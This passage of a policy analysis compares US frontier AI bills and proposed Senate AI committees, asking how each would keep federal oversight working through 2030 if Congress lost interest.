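| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | Large developers | Nothing, though rules on minimum content are due within 180 days |
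| Pay for a yearly outside audit of compliance with that framework | Large developers | Nothing |
| Send a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | Set up a confidential channel |
| Let a licensed verifier judge whether the safeguards are adequate, at least every six months | Very large developers | License a verifier |

The last duty is the most demanding, and it begins a year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier that can take on a client. If the under secretary never licensed one, the duty would never begin. The yearly audits would continue, but the auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, and only a licensed verifier judges whether that framework is good enough. If the law were neglected, companies in 2030 could be checked only against frameworks they wrote themselves.

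Neglect is quite likely, because the bill provides little for the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line among the definitions creates the under secretary. The bill authorizes no money, and its only fees would cover the cost of registering developers. It also gives no special authority to hire technical staff. Congress could still fund the office through the Commerce Department's yearly appropriation, since the office would have legal duties to perform. But appropriators would have no agreed figure to start from, and the office would be competing for money in the years when interest was low.

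State attorneys general could be a useful backup because they can sue whether or not Congress is paying attention. Under the bill they could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but only if they had first opted in to receive the reports. They would opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write, and if the under secretary never wrote them, the states might be unable to enforce the law.

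The office must review the thresholds in the law's definitions every two years, but it can only raise them. If companies learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, the office could not extend the law to those models without a new act of Congress.

#### What Congress would hear

Congress would receive three kinds of report under the FRONTIER Act. From January 2028 the under secretary would send a yearly summary of safety incidents, but it would be anonymous and aggregated, so members could not tell which company had lost control of a model. The commerce secretary would report every six months on emergency orders. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the market for verifiers, including how many were licensed and whether they were independent of the industry.

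The last of these is the most likely to survive neglect, because Congress's own auditor would write it. If the Commerce Department had licensed nobody, the report would show that. But the report would go to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, where someone would still have to read it and care about what it found.

The emergency orders would need steady attention from the secretary. A first order suspending or restricting a model would last up to 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding that the danger was still imminent. These limits would protect companies from orders that officials had forgotten, but restrictions on a dangerous model would also lapse if the department was too distracted to act.

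The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A published procedure with court review is better than an improvised one, but if the office lacked the capacity to carry it out in 2030, the government could not fall back on improvised measures such as export controls.

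#### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws are safe. States could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

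*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, defends the override as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. One standard would be cheaper for companies to follow, and five or six firms do not need three sets of auditors. The override becomes a problem if the federal standard decays. The June draft would give the states their powers back after three years, but the July bill would not, even if the federal office had no staff. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, calls it "a bold bet" to displace the state laws when the federal version "might not survive review".

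The July bill also drops the June draft's whistleblower protection. An employee could report an incident to the under secretary in confidence but would have no new protection from being fired for it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, objects to this omission and to the override. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face, and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley 2026, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

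### Trahan's revisions

In November Trahan proposed revisions that would deal with some of these weaknesses. Her version would put a Senate-confirmed official in charge of the Commerce office, let the office order companies to correct problems, and keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one.

Confirmation would bring a Senate committee back to the subject whenever the post changed hands. A new president would have to nominate someone in 2029, and senators could then ask how many verifiers had licenses and how many technical jobs were vacant. But confirmations need floor time, so the post could sit empty for months.

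Trahan's change, which would keep the stronger state laws, would do more for oversight in 2030 because California or New York could keep enforcing its rules whatever happened in Washington. It would also make the bill harder to pass, since it would remove most of what Republicans and the companies get from the deal. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in November that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, a contested bill would need four Republican votes, and overriding state laws is the obvious concession to offer for them.

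### Two plans for testing

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the government do the testing itself. Under the version they introduced in September 2025, a company could not release a model above the same computing threshold without taking part in an Energy Department program. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so one enacted in July 2027 would run until 2034. The energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and keep it up to date.

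A seven-year program could outlast one dip in interest, train a staff and build up a record of results. Government testers would also find some problems themselves instead of hearing about them from the firms. But the program would rely on yearly funding, companies that disliked mandatory testing would have good reason to want it to expire, and the plan for permanent oversight could easily go unread.

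The measure with the widest support would do much less. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the existing center into law under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish it. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

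The $20 million is small next to the industry's spending. A company counts as very large under the FRONTIER Act only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, and $20 million is 0.6% of that annual amount. Staffing is also already a problem. The LessWrong post on the implementing office says that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano recently left the center and that it is unlikely to work well soon.

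A later administration would find it harder to abolish a center established by statute than one that exists only by executive decision. In 2030 the center would probably still be open, with some staff who could evaluate a model. But it could not require a company to hand one over, because its work with companies would remain voluntary unless another law changed that.

Some other plans have no text to test in this way. The SAFE AI Act, for example, is still an outline.

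### The proposed AI committees

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has asked for a Senate select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he wrote to both party leaders after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned of an industry-wide rush to build systems that can improve themselves. Gallego wants the parties to share leadership of the committee, which would have subpoena power and produce legislative recommendations. It would cover jobs, elections, children, energy and privacy as well as national security, so frontier safety would still have to compete for the committee's time.

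Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also wants a select committee, and Hickenlooper raised the idea with the two candidates to lead the Senate Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. In a letter of 19 November, he asked them for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested a select committee that would work alongside the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

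Gallego stresses that his committee would be bipartisan, while Hickenlooper argues that a committee would keep a "constant spotlight" on AI and help present Democrats as the party Americans trust on it. A committee meant to help Democrats might get more airtime in 2027, but a Republican Senate would have little reason to keep it, just as House Republicans ended that chamber's global warming committee after winning the majority.

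Van Hollen suggested a joint committee, which would spare companies and agencies from giving the same testimony twice. A change of majority in one chamber would not necessarily end it. But unlike the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, it probably could not report bills.

Giving a select committee the power to report bills would take jurisdiction from Commerce and other committees. Maria Cantwell, in line to chair Commerce, would have good reason to resist, as would other incoming chairs who want to hold their own AI hearings. The pending bills would also favor the existing committees. The FRONTIER Act would send notice of emergency orders to the two commerce committees and the two judiciary committees, but not to a new AI committee unless the bill's sponsors amended it.

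Ted Cruz, who will lose the Commerce chair in January, objects more to the powers in these bills than to who oversees them. He would probably raise the same objection to the FRONTIER Act that he raised to Mark Warner's safety bill in September, because a company generally could not challenge a first emergency order in court until the secretary had issued a final one.

Democrats chose Schumer as their leader on 1 December, so he will control the Senate floor from January. He first took AI out of the committees and then gave it back to them, so his record does not show which approach he would favor. A select committee would take less floor time than a bill, but opponents could filibuster the resolution creating it, so he would probably need some Republican support. In the House, a bare majority can create a committee in the rules it adopts on the first day.

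A select committee created in 2027 might not survive the 2028 election unless its founding resolution made it permanent. While it existed, it could do lasting good by training staff and drafting a better statute. It would be most useful if a law also required reports to the committee and included provisions that would expire unless renewed.

### The proposals compared

Each column of the table covers one of the four parts of competent oversight. The entries show how that part would stand at the end of 2030 if the plan took effect in July 2027 and Congress passed nothing further on AI.

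| Proposal | Legal authority | Funded expert body | Flow of information | Committee able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Expired in July 2030, with state laws probably enforceable again | Center loses its statute and its fees | Federal reports end | House Science and Senate Commerce, with a deadline in 2030 |
| FRONTIER Act | Permanent, but the strongest duty depends on licensing | New office with no authorized money | Company reports and audits, yearly reports to Congress | The two commerce committees |
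| Trahan's revisions | Corrective orders, plus stronger state laws | Commerce office under a confirmed head | Depends on the final text | A Senate committee returns at each confirmation |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Mandatory testing until 2034 | Energy Department program, funded by yearly vote | Test results, and a plan for permanent oversight | Existing committees |
| Center bill | None over companies | Center authorized at $20 million a year through fiscal 2032 | Whatever companies volunteer | House Science and Senate Commerce |
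| Senate select committee | None over companies | Committee staff only, if it still exists | Subpoenas and hearings | Only if the Senate renews it and lets it report bills |
| Joint committee | None over companies | Committee staff only | Hearings, and subpoenas if its founding text allows them | Normally cannot report bills |
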